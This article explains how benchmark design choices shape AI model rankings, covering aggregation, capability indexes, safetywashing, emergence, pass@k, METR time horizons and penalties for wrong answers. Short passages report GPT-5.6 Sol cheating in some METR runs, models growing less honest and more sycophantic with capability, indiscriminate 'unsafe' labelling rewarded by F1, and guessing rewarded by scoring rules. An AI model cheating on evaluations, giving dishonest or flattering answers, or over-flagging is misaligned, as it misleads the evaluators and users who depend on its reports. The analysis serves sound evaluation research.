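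Sensitivity is how far the final ranking can shift after a change that ought to be irrelevant. For ordinal benchmarks, the researchers took the top fifth of the models and searched for the set of weaker models whose addition would most change the order of that top fifth. Adding models can't change the other models' average scores, so for cardinal benchmarks they replaced some of a test's correct answers with random ones. This moves every model's score on that test towards chance by the same proportion, so the models' order on it stays the same.

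The study covered seven cardinal benchmarks, including GLUE, SuperGLUE and MMLU, and eleven ordinal ones, drawn from HELM, its counterpart for image generators (HEIM) and a coding leaderboard. More diverse benchmarks were more sensitive, as measured by the largest share of model pairs that could swap places. The correlation between diversity and sensitivity was 0.96 for cardinal benchmarks and 0.61 for ordinal ones. SuperGLUE had a diversity of 0.13, and at most 12% of its pairs could swap. The Open LLM Leaderboard, whose six tests range from common sense to mathematics, had a diversity of 0.82, and up to 54% of its pairs could swap.

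These are worst cases, and the changes to cardinal benchmarks were hardly irrelevant. Shrinking the differences between models on one test affects the ranking just as cutting that test's weight would, and the search could replace 99% or more of a test's answers, which almost removes the test. But even when the researchers kept at least half of each test's answers, 13% of the pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard swapped and one model moved by 45% of the leaderboard's length. That limit is like letting the weights differ by a factor of two at most, while those of the Intelligence Index differ by a factor of three.

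The ordinal results are less dramatic than they look. On one HEIM leaderboard of 26 models, 40% of the pairs in the top fifth could swap. The top fifth is about five models, so 40% is four of ten pairs, and no model moved more than two places.

The trade-off follows largely from the definitions, since weights can change a ranking only where the tests disagree. The study's main contribution is therefore to show how large the effect can be. Designers who want a benchmark to cover many abilities should expect the ranking to depend on how they combine the scores.

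### When the voters agree enough

Arrow's theorem concerns rules that must work for every possible set of rankings. Gordienko and colleagues argue that this requirement is too strict for benchmarks, because real rankings have structure. They looked for structures that would let pairwise majority meet all of Arrow's other conditions.

The best known is single-peakedness, which the economist Duncan Black studied in 1948. A set of rankings is single-peaked if the models can be arranged along a line so that each voter ranks them lower the further they are from that voter's favourite in either direction. The line might run from small models to large ones, with speed favouring one end and accuracy the other. Black proved that pairwise majority voting then gives a consistent ranking if the number of voters is odd.

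The voters in this study are metrics rather than tests. HELM recorded each model's accuracy, running time and answer length on each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. With three models, single-peakedness means that one of them never comes last on any metric. On questions about human aging, a preview version of GPT-4 was the most accurate and GPT-3.5 was the fastest. An earlier GPT-4 gave the shortest answers and came second on the other two metrics, so it never came last, and it beat each rival on two of the three metrics. On formal logic, GPT-3.5 was the least accurate, GPT-4 was the slowest and Qwen1.5 gave the longest answers. Each came last once, and the majority ranking was a cycle.

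The study considers two other structures. Rankings are group-separable if every set of models can be split into two groups so that each metric ranks one group entirely above the other. They are distance-restricted if any two metrics order at most one pair of models differently.

Gordienko and colleagues checked 3,486 combinations of models and metrics. Single-peakedness held on all 57 subjects in 40.9% of the combinations, and at least one of the three structures held on all 57 in 46.5%. The results depended heavily on the metrics. The table gives the share of cases when three metrics vote, where each case covers one subject and one set of models.

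| Metrics | Single-peaked | Consistent majority ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Three of accuracy | 99.98% | 100% |
| Two of accuracy, one of efficiency | 82.39% | 99.94% |
| One of accuracy, two of efficiency | 39.79% | 80.84% |

The nearly perfect result in the first row is unsurprising, since the accuracy metrics differ only in how strictly they match the wording of an answer. In Zhang and Hardt's terms, these voters have almost no diversity. The last row is more informative because majority voting usually gave a consistent ranking even when the metrics measured different things. But many of the sets had only three to five models, and the structures became rarer as sets grew. A wider search for cycles in the same data found some in 51 of the 57 subjects.

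The results were also weaker on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning tasks. Only four met any of the conditions, though 40 gave a consistent majority ranking. On another 21, one model beat every other, but the rest formed no consistent order. The guarantees cover only the ranking within one subject or dataset, and the paper uses a different rule to merge the 57 subject rankings into one.

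*Beyond Arrow* therefore doesn't refute Zhang and Hardt, but it lets designers check whether the majority ranking is consistent before publishing it. If it isn't, they can name a model that beats all the others or, if there is none, publish a shortlist.

### Estimating ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index

Averages and voting rules are hard to apply when models have taken different tests, as they usually have, because developers stop running tests that their models have mastered. The research group Epoch AI deals with this in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by estimating an underlying ability from whatever scores exist. The method comes from item response theory, which test designers developed to compare students who sat different exams. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of a model on a test is

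score = σ(a(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty on the same scale, and a is the test's slope. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. Raising a score from 20% to 80% therefore takes about 35 points of ability on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

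A third model can link two that never took the same test. For example, if an old test and a new one both have a slope of 0.1, and model Q scores 73% on the old test and 27% on the new one, then the old test's difficulty is 10 points below Q's ability and the new test's is 10 points above it. If model P scores 50% on the old test and model R scores 50% on the new one, then R is 20 points more able than P. In practice the slopes are also unknown, so the fit estimates them together with the abilities and difficulties. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, used 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

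The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 50 to every ability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, so a gain of 10 points is half the estimated distance between those two models.

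Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on it, but this depends on the assumed curve. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. The index is better evidence that one update improved on another than that it improved twice as much as the other.

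A model's ECI can also shift even if nobody has tested it again, because new results from other models change the estimated difficulties and slopes. Epoch AI expects these shifts to be slight.

### Where on a test a gain counts most

If p is a model's expected score on a test, one more point of ability raises p by about a·p(1 − p), the slope of the curve at that point. The slope is greatest when p is 50%. On ARC-AGI, one more ECI point raises the expected score by about 5.3 percentage points when that score is 50%, but by only 1.0 when it is 95%.

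To see how much a better test score raises a model's estimated ability, we have to look at how the fit weighs the tests. Ho and colleagues used least squares, which chooses the values that minimise the squared differences between expected and observed scores. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* still estimates abilities this way for its indexes of mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. If sᵢ is the observed score on test i, and we hold the difficulties and slopes fixed and leave out a small correction term, the best estimate of ability satisfies

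Σ aᵢpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(sᵢ − pᵢ) = 0

The difference between a model's observed and expected score on each test therefore counts in proportion to aᵢpᵢ(1 − pᵢ). For a model with an ability of 145.4, an extra percentage point on ARC-AGI raises the estimate 2.6 times as much as one on WeirdML. For a model at 160, with expected scores of 96% on ARC-AGI and 76% on WeirdML, a point on WeirdML counts 1.6 times as much as one on ARC-AGI. As models improve, the tests they have nearly mastered count for less, without anyone having to choose new weights.

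The current version of the general index uses a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each quantity. It assumes that the variance around a score p is proportional to p(1 − p), so scores near 0% or 100% are less noisy. The fit gives more weight to less noisy scores, which roughly cancels the p(1 − p) in the slope. An extra percentage point therefore moves the estimate about as much at 90% as at 50%, and moves it more on tests with steep slopes and little noise.

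The same update can therefore raise a model's score by different amounts under two versions of one index, even if both use the same tests and the same formula for expected scores. In both versions, however, a nearly saturated test provides little information about ability.

### Whether one number is enough

The ECI assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false but use it as an approximation. The approximation is fairly good, since Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of tests. Tests from different categories agreed almost as well (0.68) as tests from the same category (0.79).

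In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham looked at what the single number leaves out. He used principal components, which are weighted sums of test scores chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The first component captured about half the variation, and every test that contributed much to it had a positive weight. The second gave positive weight to tests of long tasks with tools and negative weight to tests of vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on the second component were all versions of Claude, so Burnham called it "Claudiness".

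The dominant first component has two possible explanations. Models may have a single underlying ability, so improving it improves everything. Or they may have many separate abilities, which developers improve together because customers want them all. An update that raised a coding score would suggest better performance on other tasks only in the first case. Burnham takes Claudiness as slight evidence for separate abilities, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics. This evidence is weak because the second component was barely distinguishable from noise and the analysis used estimates for many missing scores.

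Later data support the pattern. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude did better on software tests than their general ECI predicted, and worse on mathematics. The mathematics gap may be closing, since the mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general ECI.

A single scale undervalues specialised updates because, if a model improves only at coding, the fit treats part of the gain as a deviation from the model's general ability. The choice of tests also affects the result. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one test into two of similar difficulty would practically double its weight, much as near-duplicate tests do in an average.

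A 2026 extension of the index gives each model four abilities, roughly corresponding to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long tasks with tools and older question-answering tests. It predicted left-out scores much better than a single scale did. But its data included people, who tend to find the puzzles easy and the science questions hard, so a single scale was bound to fit badly. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, so the method also needed extra assumptions to produce a single set of ability axes. One was that each release in a model family probably improves on the last. This is a sensible way to fill gaps, but it makes the estimates poor evidence that a particular release was an improvement.

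The same difficulty affects ratings based on users' votes. *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that a single quality score can mislead when some users want caution and others want creativity or detail.

### Safety tests that measure capability

If one general ability raises scores on most tests, it may also raise scores on tests that are supposed to measure something else. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated this for AI safety in *Safetywashing*. They took the results of 26 chat models on twelve ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning and used the first principal component, which captured 70.8% of the variation, as a capability score. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and the score on each safety test, where higher always meant safer behaviour.

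| Safety test | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, where the passage gives the answer | Answers without social bias | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
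| BBQ, where the passage doesn't give the answer | Answers without social bias | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

The capability tests had a mean correlation of 0.675 with each other, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA tracked general capability at least as closely as a typical capability test did. A developer could train a larger model, do no safety work and report the higher scores as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. More capable models tended to do worse on sycophancy, however.

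The two results for BBQ may help explain why Desai and colleagues found that it ranked models much as a reasoning test does. When the passage contains the answer, finding it mainly takes reading comprehension. BBQ includes those questions for comparison, but Ren and colleagues note that Google DeepMind had reported results on them as a safety metric.

A test with a high correlation can still be useful, because a more capable model may really cause fewer accidents, which benefits the people who use it whatever the reason. But its score can't be used to tell whether the developer did anything for safety beyond making the model more capable. A test of pure noise would have a low correlation, so a low correlation isn't evidence that a test is good. The models date from 2024 or earlier and varied enormously in size, so the correlations may not describe updates to today's leading models.

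Later work has tried to separate the two properties. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty by checking whether models state falsehoods under pressure, and scores the accuracy of their beliefs separately. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate but tended to be less honest, with a rank correlation of −0.60 between computing power and honesty. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, also concludes that capability and safety improve only partly together. It reports that training aimed at safe behaviour reduced vulnerabilities much more than general gains in capability would predict.

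More capability can also make a model more dangerous. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that the ability that makes a model a good chemistry tutor can also help someone do harm.

How closely a safety test tracks capability can depend on the metric used to score it. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran R-Judge, a test in which models label records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Its headline metric, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model identifies with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU scores, compared with only 0.16 for specificity, the share of safe records that a model labels correctly.

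F1 also rewards indiscriminate warnings. If a share π of the records are unsafe, always answering "unsafe" gives an F1 of 2π/(1 + π). In R-Judge π is 0.527, so this strategy scores 0.690, which beats five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested. All five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent, yet an update that made any of them label everything unsafe would raise its headline score.

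On AgentHarm, which asks agents to carry out harmful tasks, a weak model can look safe because failing at a task counts the same as refusing it. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm safety score and the worst R-Judge specificity of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues could compare across three tests. If its AgentHarm score came partly from incompetence, an update that improved its tool use could make it look less safe even if it refused harmful tasks just as often.

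The three tests ranked the 18 models differently, but pairwise majority gives a clear winner. With R-Judge scored by specificity, OpenAI's o3-mini beats each other model on at least two of the three tests. It also has the highest score of the 18 on GPQA Diamond, the science test.

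## Success thresholds and repeated attempts

Most component scores are counts of successes, so a designer has to decide what counts as a success before anyone can average or rank the scores. An answer that is nine tenths right may count as a pass, a fail or 0.9. The model may get one attempt or five, and unlimited computing time or very little. These choices can make the same underlying gain look enormous or hide it completely.

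### When every part has to be right

Suppose an answer has k parts, and the model gets each part right with probability s, independently of the others. With partial credit, the score is the share of parts that are right, so the expected score is s. With exact match, the model scores only if every part is right, which happens with probability s^k. The table shows three updates to a model whose answers have ten parts.

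| Chance of getting each part right | Gain with partial credit | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.55 | 5 points | 0.1% to 0.3% |
| 0.70 to 0.75 | 5 points | 2.8% to 5.6% |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 5 points | 34.9% to 59.9% |

Exact match counts an answer as correct only if every part is right, so a model that gets each part right independently with probability s scores s^k on k-part answers. The effect of a gain in s therefore depends on where s starts. The slope of s^k is k·s^(k−1), so for ten-part answers, one more percentage point in s adds about 0.02 points to the exact-match score when s is 0.50 and about 6.3 points when s is 0.95. With longer answers, the score rises steeply only at higher values of s. A model gets half of all ten-part answers fully right when s reaches 0.933, but needs 0.993 to do the same with 100-part answers.

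The parts of real answers are rarely independent. A model that misreads one column of a spreadsheet will get several figures in the same answer wrong. Its errors are therefore concentrated in fewer answers, and more of its answers are fully correct than s^k predicts. If all the parts were always right or wrong together, the exact-match score would equal s. The same reasoning applies to rubric checks that require several conditions at once, such as the one on Aurora Eggs.

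Exact match is still the right choice for some uses. A program with one wrong line may not run, so for someone who needs a working program, the last update in the table is a real 25-point gain. But that gain doesn't show that the model suddenly learned something. A threshold can also be so high that it no longer distinguishes between models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch AI's own work tasks, and none met the standard that the organisation expects of an employee. All six therefore get the same result, even though they include the two with the highest ECI scores.

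### The dispute over emergent abilities

The same arithmetic underlies a long dispute about whether language models acquire abilities suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo proposed instead that the jumps came from the researchers' choice of metric. If a model's chance of getting each digit of a sum right rises smoothly with its size, the exact-match score on the whole sum will stay near zero and then shoot up.

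"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested in three ways whether sudden jumps in ability come from the choice of metric. First, it rescored arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family by how far each was from the right one. Quanta Magazine reported that larger models got more and more of the digits right, with no sudden jump. Second, in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, it found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact match and an all-or-nothing multiple-choice score. Third, it made image-processing networks seem to acquire abilities suddenly by scoring them with similarly strict metrics.

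Alpay and Alakkad (2026), in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, asked a group of recent weak and mid-range models for answers with several fields. The exact-match score stayed near zero until it jumped for a single model, while a graded score rose smoothly from model to model. They also derived how much exact match delays the jump. If the error on one part shrinks with a model's scale λ as aλ^(−α), requiring k correct parts instead of one multiplies the scale needed for a given success rate by about k^(1/α). With ten parts and α = 0.5, the required scale is about 100 times larger.

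Other researchers accept that strict metrics can create jumps but have also found sharp changes without them. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters. They compared each model's test scores with its pre-training loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of its training text. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (two collections of exam questions and two of school mathematics problems), models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. Small models did as well as large ones with the same loss.

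Du and colleagues rescored the exam questions with two continuous metrics, the probability that the model gave to the right answer and the Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, so lower is better. Both metrics improved once the loss passed the threshold.

The Brier score had also been improving before the threshold, but this is weak support for Schaeffer and colleagues, because a Brier score can improve while the model gets no better at picking the right answer. Suppose a model gives the right option out of four a probability of 25%. If it moves the other 75% from one wrong option to an even spread over all three, its Brier score improves from 1.125 to 0.75. The probability of the right answer is therefore better evidence, and it stayed flat before the threshold. Still, Du and colleagues found that scores rose gradually after the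 threshold rather than jumping. On the mathematics problems, they used exact match, and one wrong step can spoil the final number, so the s^k effect could still account for the flat stretch.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue that both sides overlooked chance. They trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, repeating the training from hundreds of random starting points. At many model sizes, the results fell into two clusters, one of models that had learned to add longer numbers and one of models that hadn't. Making the models larger gradually raised the probability of success, so the average score rose fairly smoothly, but the most common result jumped. The clusters remained when they replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted digit.

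They found similar clusters in a small pretrained model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, after resetting its last attention layer and output layer in 80 random ways and training it on a mixture of news and exam questions. With 5% exam questions, most runs scored close to zero. With 10%, some runs still scored close to zero, while others reached 25% or more, the score expected from guessing among four options. With more than 20%, every run scored around 25% or higher. The split also appeared in the loss. But a model that scores zero on a four-option test has usually failed to answer in the required form, so this experiment is better evidence of a sudden change in answer format than in knowledge.

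Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a jump in an exact-match score is not, by itself, evidence that a model changed abruptly. They left open whether every jump would disappear under a better metric, and the later experiments give good reason to think that some wouldn't. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, reaches much the same conclusion. However, the evidence for real jumps comes from models far smaller than today's leading ones, because nobody can afford to train a leading model 80 times. A developer who sees a sudden gain between two releases can at least rescore the same answers with partial credit, and if the jump disappears, the metric probably created it.

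### One success in k attempts, or k successes in k

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may solve a task once and fail the next time. If it succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, a designer can report any of three scores:

- **pass@1**, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, which is p;
- **pass@k**, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k;
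- **pass^k**, the chance that all k attempts succeed, which is p^k.

Suppose an update raises p, the chance of solving a task on a single attempt, from 0.6 to 0.7. With five independent attempts, pass@5 (the chance that at least one succeeds) rises from 0.990 to 0.998, and pass^5 (the chance that all five succeed) rises from 0.078 to 0.168. A developer reporting pass@5 would have almost nothing to announce, while one reporting pass^5 for the same model could say that its reliability had more than doubled. On very hard tasks, the improvement is easier to see in pass@5. If p rises from 0.02 to 0.04, pass@5 nearly doubles, from 0.096 to 0.185, while pass^5 stays below one in a million.

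Pass@k suits tasks where the user can easily recognise a success, such as a proof that a computer can check or a program with a thorough set of tests. It also suits some tests of dangerous abilities, because an attacker who can keep trying may need only one success. A high pass@5 is little use if nobody can tell which of the five attempts was right. Pass^k is better for an agent that handles refunds without supervision, where each customer gets one attempt and the company needs every attempt to succeed. Pass@1 is the relevant figure for someone who asks once and uses the answer.

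All of these calculations assume that every task is equally hard. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page by the non-profit METR that tracks the length of tasks AI agents can complete, gives a counterexample. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

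Suppose the agent succeeded half the time on the tasks with mixed results, which would make its overall pass@1 0.5. Putting 0.5 into the formulas gives a pass@5 of 0.97 and a pass^5 of 0.03. The true figures, found by calculating the scores for each task and then averaging, are 0.66 and 0.34. They are much closer together because extra attempts make no difference on tasks where the agent always succeeds or always fails.

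Two different updates could each raise pass@1 from 0.5 to 0.6. One makes the agent more consistent, raising its success rate on the mixed tasks from 50% to 80%. The other lets the agent reliably solve some tasks it used to fail every time, equal to a tenth of all the tasks. Pass^5 rises to 0.44 in both cases. Only pass@5 distinguishes the updates, rising to 0.67 with the first and 0.76 with the second.

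If a model succeeds in c of n runs on a task, an unbiased estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes. This is C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The corresponding estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k). A model with four successes in six runs has an estimated pass^2 of 6/15, or 0.40, whereas squaring its success rate would give 0.44.

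### METR's time horizon at 50% and 80%

METR's best-known metric is the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them.

To estimate it, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts success from the human time t:

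P(success) = σ(b(ln H − ln t))

Here σ is the same S-shaped function that Epoch AI uses for the ECI, H is the 50% horizon, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the probability to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, H·4^(−1/b). Both horizons come from the same curve, and their ratio depends only on b.

METR published new results on November 20, 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Slightly older models show the effect of the threshold more clearly, because METR's data file has both horizons for each of them. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists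 the values as of October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

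Opus 4.6 has almost twice the horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 50% success, but a shorter one at 80%. Its success rate is lower on shorter tasks but falls more slowly as tasks get longer. The two models' success curves cross at about 73%, so any threshold above that would put Gemini ahead.

The threshold also affects which release looks like the larger advance. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.4 and the 80% horizon by only 1.4. From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 1.5 and the 80% horizon by 2.7. Across both releases, the two horizons grew by similar factors, 3.6 at 50% and 3.8 at 80%. The confidence intervals are wide enough that none of these differences is certain, and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable on this set of tasks.

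The choice of threshold matters much less for the trend across many models. METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, and its current fit for models since 2023 has a doubling time of about 129 days. At that rate, if the 80% horizon is a sixth of the 50% horizon, as it roughly is for three of the five models above, it will reach any given length about 11 months later. Two people who agree on every test result could therefore disagree by almost a year about when AI became able to do a day's work, if one uses the 50% threshold and the other uses 80%.

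Errors in the human times also affect the trend less than the level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Accounting for failed human attempts, however, raised the horizons themselves by 28–47%.

Even when the doubling time is steady, some doublings are easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to data from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. An update that makes a model only slightly more capable can multiply its horizon several times if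 the horizon crosses that range.

How evaluators count runs in which a model cheats can matter more than the success threshold. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in some of its runs on METR's tasks. Its 50% time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement.

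The choice of tasks can also matter more than the success threshold. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% benchmark horizons with data that OpenAI and Google had published on their own internal work. The benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, whereas moving from 50% to 80% success shortens the horizons in the table by a factor of four to ten. Naam's benchmark figures are extrapolations from ECI scores, so the exact multiples deserve little weight. But a gap in this direction is plausible, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier work.

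Impossible tasks may also explain part of the gap. If more than a fifth of a workload's tasks at every length are impossible, no model can have an 80% horizon on it, though a model could still have a 50% horizon. This problem would be far worse at 99%, which is one reason METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would also require many more tasks, and very short ones.

### Fixed budgets

An agent can keep working for a long time, so the designer has to set a budget B, in money, hours or tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). The score is then the probability that the agent gets the right result within B. A tight budget rewards updates that make a model faster or more economical, while a generous one rewards updates that let it make use of extra time.

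METR sets token and time limits for its time-horizon runs, but it also checks whether each model had enough tokens. An update that let a model get the same results with half the tokens would therefore hardly change its horizon. If the token limit cut off many runs, the same update could lengthen the horizon considerably.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which the budget was human time. METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight.

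Suppose a designer used that result as the pass mark. With a four-hour limit, neither group would typically pass. With six hours, only the people using Fable 5 would. With eight, both would, and the newer model would again appear to offer no advantage. Reporting the time needed to reach the mark, or the speed of the program after eight hours, would avoid this problem. The experiment was small and measured people working with AI rather than agents on their own, but any test with a pass mark and a time limit can hide an improvement in this way.

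A dollar budget also determines how many attempts a model gets. Suppose one model succeeds 70% of the time at $5 per attempt, and another succeeds 30% of the time at $1. The expensive model has the higher pass@1. But with $5 to spend on each task and a reliable way to check the results, the cheap model gets five attempts and succeeds 83% of the time. If its developer halved the price without improving the model, it would get ten attempts and succeed 97% of the time.

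## Whether a wrong answer costs more than no answer

On most tests, a model gets zero points for a wrong answer and zero for declining to answer. If a right answer is worth one point and the model's best answer has probability p of being right, answering scores p points on average, so it is better than declining whenever p is above zero. Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each, and a model replies "I don't know" to 20 of them. An update that made it guess at random on those 20 would raise its score by about five points, even though it would know no more than before.

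*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this incentive helps explain why models still hallucinate, or state plausible falsehoods. A model first learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the paper's theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage. Later training could teach it to admit ignorance, but developers compare models mainly on tests that reward guessing. If two models know the same facts, one that always guesses will score higher on these tests than one that sometimes abstains.

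Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro, HLE and the programming test SWE-bench, and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model rates replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Even WildBench may favour guessing, because its instructions assign 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors but 3 or 4 to one that doesn't help the user, a description that fits "I don't know".

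Ten tests is a small sample, but developers cite most of them when they release models, so the survey is good evidence that the incentive exists. It does not show how much of the hallucination in current models the incentive causes. Measuring that would require training models under different scoring rules and comparing them.

### Setting the penalty

The obvious remedy is to subtract k points for each wrong answer. Answering then earns p − k(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). A designer who wants answering to pay only above a confidence of t can set t = k/(1 + k) and solve for the penalty:

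k = t/(1 − t)

A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of one point, 75% requires three (the paper mistakenly prints two), 80% requires four, and 90% requires nine. With a one-point penalty, the update that guessed blindly on 20 questions would lose about ten points instead of gaining five.

A designer who dislikes negative scores can give t points for an abstention and none for a wrong answer. The ranking of models stays the same, because this only shifts and rescales every score.

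Kalai and colleagues want designers to build such penalties into the main benchmarks instead of adding specialised hallucination tests, because the many tests that reward guessing would outweigh them. They also want designers to state the threshold in each question. If the threshold is secret, a model that often declines to answer may score best under one penalty and a model that rarely declines may score best under another, so a developer has to guess which penalty applies. Stating the threshold lets one model, in principle, do well at every threshold by adjusting how readily it answers.

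### Accuracy and hallucination in AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, the test of factual recall in the Intelligence Index, already penalises wrong answers. The test instructs models to answer only if they are confident, and a judge sorts each response into one of four categories (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). If the right figure is 24.8, for example, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a statement that the model isn't certain is an abstention.

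Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is

incorrect / (partially correct + incorrect + abstained)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* mistakenly defines it as the share of all answers that are wrong. But the article also reports 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which would add up to more than 100% under that definition.

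The test also has a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Each wrong answer therefore carries a one-point penalty, so answering raises the net score on average only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

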